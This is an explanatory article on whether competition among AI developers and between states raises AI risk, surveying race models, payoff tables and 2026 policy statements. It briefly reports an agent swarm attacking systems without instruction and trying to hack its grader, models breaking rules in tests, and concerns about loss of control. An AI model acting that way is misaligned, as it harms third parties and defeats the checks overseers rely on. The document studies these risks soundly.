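# Does competition among developers of powerful AI make its risks better or worse?

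## What competition and risk mean here

Companies and governments are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most people in the debate agree that such systems could do great harm, but disagree about whether competition makes that harm more likely. One camp expects rivals to take fewer precautions because precautions take time. Another answers that somebody will build the systems anyway, so what matters is who has them first. Powerful AI here means AI that can do most skilled work. It includes software agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the robots and weapons they can direct.

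Suppose a developer (a company or state project that builds the most capable systems) has trained a new model and doubts that it is safe. In tests the model sometimes broke its rules to finish a task, and the engineers do not know why. They want three more months for testing. The developer believes its nearest rival is four months behind, so its lead (the distance to the next developer, in months of progress) would cover the delay. But the four-month figure is a guess, because leading companies keep systems in-house that are more capable than the ones they offer the public, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note. If the rival is really two months behind, it will finish first while the developer is still testing, and it may have tested its own system less. If the developer goes ahead now, it takes the risk of an unsafe model itself, perhaps when the rival was too far behind to overtake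 it.

Real developers describe their position in much the same way. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called building the technology too fast "reckless", and wrote that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, is a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. It states that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. For instance, a company that holds back a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. The report makes a similar point about countries. A government may hesitate over safety measures that would slow its own industry,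 particularly if it thinks other governments are not taking comparable ones. These are claims about incentives, which a firm can resist.

Even a monopolist would have a reason to underspend on safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so the developer does not pay their full cost. Competition adds the fear of falling behind. When that fear leads rivals to lower their safety effort in response to one another, the result is called a race to the bottom. In a race to the top, rivals raise their safety effort in response to one another because staff, customers or the public reward care. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the race to the bottom as a collective-action problem, in which each participant responds reasonably to what it expects of the others and all of them end up less safe. It also acknowledges that liability, coordination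 and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the result.

### Firms against firms, states against states

The word "race" covers two contests, one between companies and one between countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, puts AI developers and "state-like actors" under one heading, "competitive dynamics". Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal distinguishes the two contests in a remark that appears in The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?* If Anthropic alone slows down, Higgins wrote, it falls behind OpenAI, its main US rival. If every US developer slows down, the United States would probably fall behind China.

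Firms compete for customers, staff and investors' money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a few unregulated companies racing for market share and investor cash as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But a government can regulate those companies. A law that required every US developer to run the same tests would remove most of what a company gains by skipping them. It would not bind a developer in Beijing, and no authority can make rules for the United States and China the way Congress can for Anthropic and OpenAI.

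Rivalry between states, unlike rivalry between companies, also risks war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three ways a race between the superpowers could go wrong: a rival overtakes, the race starts a war, or humans lose control of the AI. The paper gives Taiwan as an example. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status, so an AI race raises the stakes of a conflict that many people already fear.

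Competition between states and competition between firms reinforce each other. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reported President Trump's argument that the United States must not slow down because it would lose its lead over China. That argument makes competition between states a reason not to restrain competition between firms. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected that inference in a September 2026 post, writing that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (reproduced in Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*). Amodei's proposals treat firms and states separately: Anthropic lets in outside evaluators on its own, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards, and governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He expects some of the agreements between companies to need government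 support because the law makes them difficult.

The main competitors in December 2026 include five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. On 29 September 2026, all five and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers use, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on what the White House calls "super intelligence", according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Alberto, in the September commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, judged that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and that the others will struggle to catch up, though Google in particular could still prove this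 wrong.

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They have far less computing power than their American rivals. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing, China 15 percent and the European Union about 5 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). The kind of race that worries people is one in which arriving earlier than rivals is worth a great deal, so each side gains by going faster. Whether the Chinese state is in such a race is a separate question. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, even though its companies compete hard for users.

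### Three harms

Semafor's summary of an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 lists the main fears: AI itself could seize power, individuals could create biological weapons, and autocratic states could use AI for repression. Each is an example of a wider class of harm, and what goes wrong is different in each class.

Accidents happen when AI systems do things nobody wanted. Amodei describes one from the summer of 2026 that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, and also tried to hack into the "grader" that judged their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built or run them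 and those people cannot stop them.

Misuse happens when an AI system works as its user wishes but the user is dangerous, such as a criminal, terrorist or hostile hacker who gets hold of a system meant for ordinary customers. How much harm such a person can do depends on the system's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices real help in developing a biological weapon.

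The remaining harm is power concentrated in the hands of an owner, meaning the person, company or state that controls the finished machines. The machines and their safeguards work as the owner intends, and the danger comes from the owner's aims. In his January essay, extracts of which appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named China's government first among the worrying owners. He named AI companies as the next tier of risk, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one. Better engineering does not protect against this harm, because a perfectly obedient machine is more useful to a tyrant than one that sometimes refuses.

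Bengio and colleagues sort risks a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their chapters on systemic risk cover labour markets and human autonomy, but there is no separate chapter on concentrated power. Their statement about speed and safety therefore mostly concerns accidents and misuse, and is not a verdict on competition as a whole.

### Why the direction depends on the harm

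Competition can vary in the number of developers and in how fast they push each other to work. Pace matters most for accidents, because testing takes time and a developer who fears being overtaken has less time to test. The number of developers also matters, since each additional one could make a mistake.

Misuse depends more on the number of developers. A terrorist needs only one capable supplier with weak safeguards, so the least careful capable developer determines how well everyone is protected. The risk is greatest when developers publish their models for anyone to download and alter, because outsiders can then run them beyond the developer's control. But the same systems also help defenders, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects them to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI. More suppliers could therefore mean better defences as well as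 more attackers.

The risk of concentrated power, by contrast, is lower when powerful AI has several strong owners, because they can check one another. But a very fast race may still concentrate power if one winner gets so far ahead that it can dominate all rivals for good.

If the US government merged the country's five developers into one project under public supervision, the race between them would end. The engineers could take their three extra months, and one set of safeguards would cover every American system. This looks like progress on accidents and misuse, provided that foreign rivals are not close behind. But it would also put the country's most powerful AI systems under one command, which every later president would inherit. If instead fifty developers around the world had equally powerful systems, none could dominate the rest, but anyone looking for a system without safeguards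 could try all fifty.

Altman warned that AI could go very badly in two ways, through loss of control or through too much power in too few hands, and called for a "narrow middle path" between them. People who disagree about whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous may therefore agree on every fact but be thinking of different harms. They have to name the harm they mean and say how bad it is compared with the others. Someone who thinks loss of control could kill everyone will accept much more concentrated power to avoid it than someone who thinks it is unlikely.

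### Why robots and weapons count

States compete for military strength as well as markets, and AI models that can plan a long task on a computer can also help choose targets or direct drones. AI accidents so far have mainly involved software, where a faulty agent can steal files or shut down a service. Military use adds the risk that a faulty weapon kills people or, in a crisis, starts a war that neither government chose.

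Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would speed up military AI, leaving officials less time to decide in a crisis and more reason to let machines decide, even about nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand", a system for automating the decision to launch nuclear missiles, is a precedent, and they think such a system might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. They concede that a machine might decide more rationally than a human, but it might also miss what any human would grasp, and an enemy might manipulate it. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure that all nuclear powers would keep to such a limit.

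AI weapons also make it harder to know who is ahead, because tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, whereas planes and missiles are easy to count. Two governments may each believe that they would win, which has led to wars before. Robots can also help concentrate power, because a ruler who has them depends less on soldiers and police who might refuse an order.

### Four positions and four questions

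There are four main positions in this argument. The first is that a race towards powerful machines makes disaster more likely whoever wins, so the competitors should slow down or stop. The second is that the machines will come in any case, so the real choice is between a democratic and an authoritarian owner. Anthropic argued this in a policy paper on the year 2028, writing that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". The third is that competition reduces the risks, because rivals vie for the trust of staff and customers and because no single owner can dominate while others are close. The fourth is that the leader should use part of its lead to improve safety without giving the lead up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* presents Amodei's plan in this way, as slowing down but not so far that China overtakes.

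One person can combine these four positions, as Amodei does. He fears a race to the bottom, opposes letting authoritarian states build AI first, counts on a race to the top, and wants to slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. He also admits that these positions are in tension, because being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

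Differences of value account for part of the disagreement, but much of it turns on four questions of fact:

- Do rivals under pressure really cut back on safety? The case against racing needs them to do so often and by enough to matter, and the case for competition needs the rewards for care to be stronger.
- Would rivals carry on if the leader slowed down? The owners argument assumes that they would. Followers that depend on copying the leader's work might slow down with it.
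- Would the winner's identity decide the outcome? Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models turns into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to bring that about.
- Can rivals make an agreement and check that the others keep it? If they can, a developer or a state has a way to slow down without simply handing over its place.

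The answer may be different for competition among US companies than for competition between the United States and China. US companies could agree on common tests under a federal law even if the US and Chinese governments agreed on nothing. A developer may also be confident that it is months ahead of its American rivals without knowing how far a Chinese rival has come.

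## The case that racing makes AI more dangerous

The main argument against racing is that a developer that hurries keeps most of what it gains but bears only part of the added risk. Precautions take time and money, and in a race most of the reward goes to whoever arrives first, while much of the harm falls on people other than the developer.

Some people inside the companies share the worry. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep growing its systems responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model with large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

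Economists and game theorists have tried to work out when rivals would cut safety even though all of them fear a disaster. Their models are simple and reach different conclusions on some points, such as whether having more rivals helps. But the models show which conditions make a race dangerous, and so what someone who denies the danger would have to dispute.

### A race in which caution costs speed

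*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, based on its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by being less careful. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk, because only the winner's AI ever runs.

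A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds safely, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe success than its own. It ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, because it has to make up the gap in skill. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth to it. If it stays out of the leader's way, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets (1 − e)s. It will undercut if

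s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level that does not tempt its rival to try to overtake it. If Δ is at least e, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would give up all its precautions for even a small chance of its own. If the teams mind losing less, so that e = 0.5, the same lead gives the leader a safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent, with no change in either team's skill or in the technology. Doubling the lead to 0.6 while e stays at 1 would have the same effect.

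In this model, a race is therefore most dangerous when it is close and the rivals dread each other's victory. The pressure comes from the team that is behind, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar behaviour among players in a laboratory race. Armstrong and colleagues do not ask whether the enmity is deserved. A government may have good reasons to fear what its rival would do with powerful AI, but if the rival feels the same, their race is more likely to end in disaster.

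The number of teams matters too. This is clearest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, µ. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing to a successful rival. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = µ/(en). Doubling the number of teams halves safety, because a team that would probably lose gains little by being careful.

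The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives this chance for teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, and a weak team seldom wins. When everyone's capability is public, a strong team also takes risks if a rival is close behind, so the likely winner is less careful. However, additional teams reduce the danger if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

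The 2013 model's finding about information rests on the extreme assumption that the slightest edge in score guarantees winning the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examined races in which a small lead improves a state's chances without settling the result. In these races, learning about a rival can raise or lower the danger. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close, which gives both more reason to cut corners. The study also found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. These results make it risky to conclude from the 2013 model that developers should hide their progress from one another.

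### A near prize and a distant one

The teams in that model choose their safety level once. Real developers choose again every few months and can sometimes see what their rivals did, so a careful developer could threaten to drop its own precautions if a rival drops theirs. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that this threat works only if the prize is far away.

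The simulations follow a population of developers who race in pairs over many rounds and tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some developers always take safety precautions, some never do, and some reciprocate, starting carefully and then doing whatever their rival did in the previous round. Developers who skip precautions move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Each round brings a small benefit, set at 4 in the main simulations, and the first to finish wins 10,000.

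If the race lasts 100 rounds, the final prize is worth 100 per round, far more than the per-round benefit of 4. Recklessness then takes over unless a setback is very likely. Reciprocating does not help, because a developer that responds only after the first round is already behind. If the race lasts a million rounds, the final prize is worth only 0.01 per round and hardly matters. Careful and reciprocating developers then do well, and reciprocating works even when nobody else is good at detecting unsafe work.

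A revised version, Han, Pereira and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), calculates how large the risk must be for caution to spread on its own when the prize is near. A careful developer has speed 1, a reckless one has speed v, and recklessness ends in a setback with probability p. Two careful developers split the prize, and each half counts as 1. Two reckless developers also split it, but they reach it v times as fast and keep their gains with probability 1 − p, so each gets v(1 − p). The careful pair is better off if p is greater than 1 − 1/v.

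But a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, worth 2v(1 − p), and the careful one gets nothing. Over one race against each kind of rival, caution earns 1 and recklessness earns 3v(1 − p), so caution spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). If recklessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, recklessness spreads even though developers would all do better by being careful, and this is where Han and colleagues think regulation is needed. Above 0.78, caution spreads without regulation. Below 0.33, developers do better by taking the risk, so a rule against it would leave them worse off. But Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff among developers, so harm to the general public could justify a rule even below 0.33.

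How close developers think they are to winning the race matters as much as how close they really are. Han and colleagues warned in 2019 that announcing the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the work people do, might lead developers to race faster and take fewer precautions. By September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, were speaking openly of AGI's arrival.

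### The keenest competitor sets the level

A company might join the race hoping to be its most careful member. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gives a reason to doubt that this would reduce the danger. The paper starts from 1942, when physicists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might set off a reaction that would destroy life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled his first reaction as "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Polborn calls the idea of such an exact estimate "pure fantasy".

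In the model, each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger and improve its chances of winning, but if anyone loosens them beyond some unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk depends only on the loosest competitor. A competitor that is stricter than its rivals lowers its own chances of winning without making anyone safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match theirs. All the competitors end up at the same level, even if some care much more about safety than others. Whether they stay there depends only on the competitor that most wants to win, because it has the strongest reason to loosen further.

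How reckless competitors become depends on how much a small advantage improves their odds of winning. In a numerical example, Polborn compares two cases in which two rivals value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe. If a product that is 1 percent stronger has about 3 percent better odds, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent. If it has about 35 percent better odds, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent.

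With five competitors instead of two, these figures fall to 4 and 32 percent, so more rivals make this race safer. A small improvement is less likely to win the race against four rivals than against one, so each competitor gains less by taking a risk, while its own destruction would be just as bad. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case, unless they value the prize more than survival. The United States and China would be such a pair if we count only governments.

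In this model, the stricter company cannot persuade its rivals, win customers by being trustworthy, or show them that a precaution is cheaper than they thought. Anyone who hopes to make the industry safer by competing in it is relying on one of those effects.

### Racing for a prize that is not worth the risk

In a later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

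The two papers make different assumptions about newcomers. In the earlier model, a new competitor has its own product and lowers everyone's chance of winning. In the later model, it takes a share of a fixed stock of resources, and whatever it adds to speed is taken from safety. So how another developer affects the danger may depend on whether it builds new data centres or competes for chips and engineers that others would have used more carefully.

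Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that once the market passes a critical size, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose a firm values a catastrophe at −100, and its rivals' race has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Staying out is then worth −20. Joining raises the chance of catastrophe to 22 percent, but it also gives the firm a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 40 if there is no catastrophe. Joining is worth about −14, so the firm joins, although it would prefer that there were no race.

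This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI and build it at the same time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reached a similar result by a different method. It describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as the potential catastrophe worsens. If so, convincing competitors that the danger is great will not be enough to slow them down.

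Limiting the supply of computing power would not always help. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources can make them safer, because they can pursue both speed and safety. The researchers see some merit in merging firms, in a cautious public project, and in commitments to go slowly that rivals believe, since these give the rivals a reason to slow down too. Their model leaves out the danger of concentrated power, which mergers would increase.

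### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

A developer may hurry because it wants its profits soon, because it ignores the harm it might do to others, or because it fears losing to a rival. Only the last is a race in the ordinary sense, and the remedies differ. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes.

In the model, three developers progress from AI that can automate the programming of AI systems to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The more computing power they put into research, the sooner they reach that point and the less time they have to learn how to make the systems safe. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a developer to accept the delay. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the hazard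 is small.

If a single rule bound all three developers and aimed at their joint profit, they would accept a month's delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 percent, enough to make up for the postponed profits. A developer in the race requires a reduction of 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 percentage points again make up for postponed profits. Another 0.50 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it needs three times the reduction. The remaining 7.5 arises because a month's delay improves its rivals' chances of winning the market.

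In Gan's scenario, racing developers spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest at 7.5 so that developers would spend half their computing power on research. The 7.5 is therefore how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race that fast, and nobody has observed it in the market. The common rule serves only the developers' joint profit, so the 69 months take no account of what the public would lose by waiting for better medicines or cheaper services.

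Removing the contest alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. Making each developer count all the hazard it creates, while keeping the contest, reduces it to 33 percent. Each change has a large effect because the two pressures multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. Gan averages over the order in which the two are removed and attributes 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap, less than the neglect of harm to others.

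The method cannot measure the effect of a race if the danger is much lower than that. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers would spend at least half their computing power on research even without a race. In surveys, AI researchers put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that these surveys were about AI in general, and that a rapid advance at full speed should be more dangerous. Someone who thinks 5 percent is right even for a rapid advance should expect developers to rush with or without a race, and should worry more about harm to the public than about the race.

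Within those limits, the scenario shows how hard it is to escape the race with any single measure. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only part of the way, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three raise safety work from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance falls to 54 percent, because they use some of the added safety to develop AI faster. Gan therefore expects the September accord with President Trump to have little effect on speed, since it asks for controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development. The chance of catastrophe would also rise with the number of developers, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four.

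In Gan's model, if every developer published each advance at once, no one could get ahead, because each developer's research would advance all of them. Developers would then slow to the pace of the common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because their teams learn how strong a rival is, whereas Gan's developers receive what the rival has made. In practice, companies publish late and hold some research back, and whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals and people who would misuse it.

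### When each side would hold back if it trusted the other

Students who grasp the danger of AI often ask "Why are we still building this?", according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher. The usual answer is that the competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The teacher rejects that answer in the post's title. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, worked out the conditions under which the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

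Suppose two countries each choose between careful and fast development, and one of them will build AGI first. The first gets a payoff A and the second a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one is careful, its chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either goes fast, both lose c because of the added danger.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. If the danger lowers each side's payoff by 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with the US figure first.

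| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US fast** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 7 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If China goes fast, the United States gets 5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Going fast is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both go fast and get 5, though each would have gotten 6 if both had been careful. A promise to be careful would not hold, because each side would gain by breaking it.

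Now suppose the danger costs each side 3.

| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| **US careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US fast** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China is careful, the United States now does better by being careful too, scoring 6 instead of 5. But if China goes fast, the United States still does better by going fast, scoring 3 instead of 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side holds back only if it is sure the other will too. The countries can settle on both being careful or both racing, and each needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

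The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B), the advantage from going fast while the other is careful, is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. In the example that advantage is 2. A government that expects enormous benefits from being first is in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that no owner could control the machines sees a very large c, and so an assurance game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar division for firms and quote a hint that some company leaders see themselves in an assurance game. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so."

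Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way. Suppose instead that the United States believes c is 3 and China believes it is 1. China then goes fast whatever the United States does, and the United States, expecting this, goes fast too. Persuading one government that the danger is serious therefore does not stop the race unless its rival comes to agree.

They also considered countries that choose again and again until AGI arrives. A country can then threaten to go fast if the other does, and the threat can hold both back as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings reasonable benefits in the meantime. Once AGI may be only a round away, a country has hardly any time left to retaliate. Han and colleagues found the same for developers who reciprocate, which suggests that restraint is easier to establish early.

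### What the argument assumes

In all these models, being ahead brings a large reward, and the danger shrinks if that reward does. When Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arriving early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Coming second matters less if customers can easily switch to a better AI system a few months later. It would matter most in a race for military domination.

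The models also assume that developers do not pay for most of the harm they cause. Laws could partly change that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability would deter firms from deploying unsafe AGI even when the risk is extinction, though governments would have to design it before a disaster because there might be no one left to sue afterwards.

The most important assumption is that safety slows a team down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score. If it took off only half a unit, the second team would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake, and the leader's safety level would double to 2Δ/e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 40 percent. If safety did not slow a team down at all, the leader would take every precaution, and if it made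 a team faster, rivals would compete to be more careful.

Some safety work also improves the product. A coding agent that deletes files or ignores instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality, so fierce competition should produce a good deal of safety against many types of accident. Abraham and colleagues mention that a fast developer might also cause small accidents, lose public support and end up behind.

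But the same paper on insurance argues that AI companies neglect research into rare catastrophes that have not happened yet. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files, but they cannot tell that a developer spent three months checking whether its model would behave differently when unobserved and found that it would not. This kind of research delays releases and wins few customers, but it matters most for preventing loss of control. The case against racing is therefore much stronger for rare disasters than for everyday faults, and a company that keeps making its products more reliable may still be cutting the research that would prevent the worst outcome.

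## The case that the real choice is who owns the machines

Under the owners argument, a government can accept that racing makes disaster more likely and still decide to race. It may believe that somebody will build powerful machines within a few years whatever it does, so its choices affect only who controls them. Slowing down would then leave the danger in place and put a worse owner in charge of the machines.

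On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei had called on the AI industry to slow down, a reporter asked President Trump whether it should. Trump gave the shortest version of the case, replying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He repeated the slogan the next day in a post that appears in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), adding that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On 22 September he declared that the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader, according to Datoc (2026) in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a supplier of AI software to armed forces, described the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries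 China and Russia own AI" in a remark that appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Written out in full, with "we" standing for the United States and its democratic allies, the argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful machines soon, whatever any one country or company decides.
2. Whoever builds them first, or builds the strongest, will gain great power over everyone else.
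3. One of the likely owners is an authoritarian state, in practice China.
4. Even if the machines work safely, the world will be much worse if that state wins than if we win.
5. So if we slow down, we hand the outcome to that state.

People can make this argument and still accept that the machines are dangerous. Trump largely denies the danger, saying that critics are "bringing up things that won't happen". The more careful proponents think that AI might kill a great many people, and they have to weigh that risk against the risk of losing.

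### Why they think nobody can stop

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) makes the most detailed case that the machines will be built regardless of who holds back. It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for weeks and can control robots through a computer. Amodei thought the method was too simple to contain, since such a system more or less emerges from enough data and computing power. He argued that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back. He saw no way to make those states keep a promise to stop.

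Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached the same conclusion in his widely read essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared AI with nuclear weapons to argue that a treaty would fail. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals, but each kept thousands of warheads, so a government that cheated by building some more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI gave total superiority, a government could gain that superiority by cheating. He also thought that any government alarmed enough about AI to want a treaty would be just as alarmed about falling behind.

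A reader on LessWrong, a forum that carries the text of Amodei's essay, raised a good objection. Amodei dismisses confident predictions that AI will turn against humanity because he thinks neat arguments about complicated systems often prove wrong. The reader asked why his own prediction that rivals would never agree to slow down should be any easier to get right, since it also rests on a neat argument about a complicated system. Governments might think differently after a serious accident, for example.

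In January Amodei saw room only for a "slight moderation" in speed. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking for a real slowdown, because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because of the attack by OpenAI's agents that involved Hugging Face. But he still thought the question of who owns the machines limited how far to slow down. Bauschard quotes him agreeing with the US Treasury secretary that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". In Bauschard's account, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

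### What the winner gains

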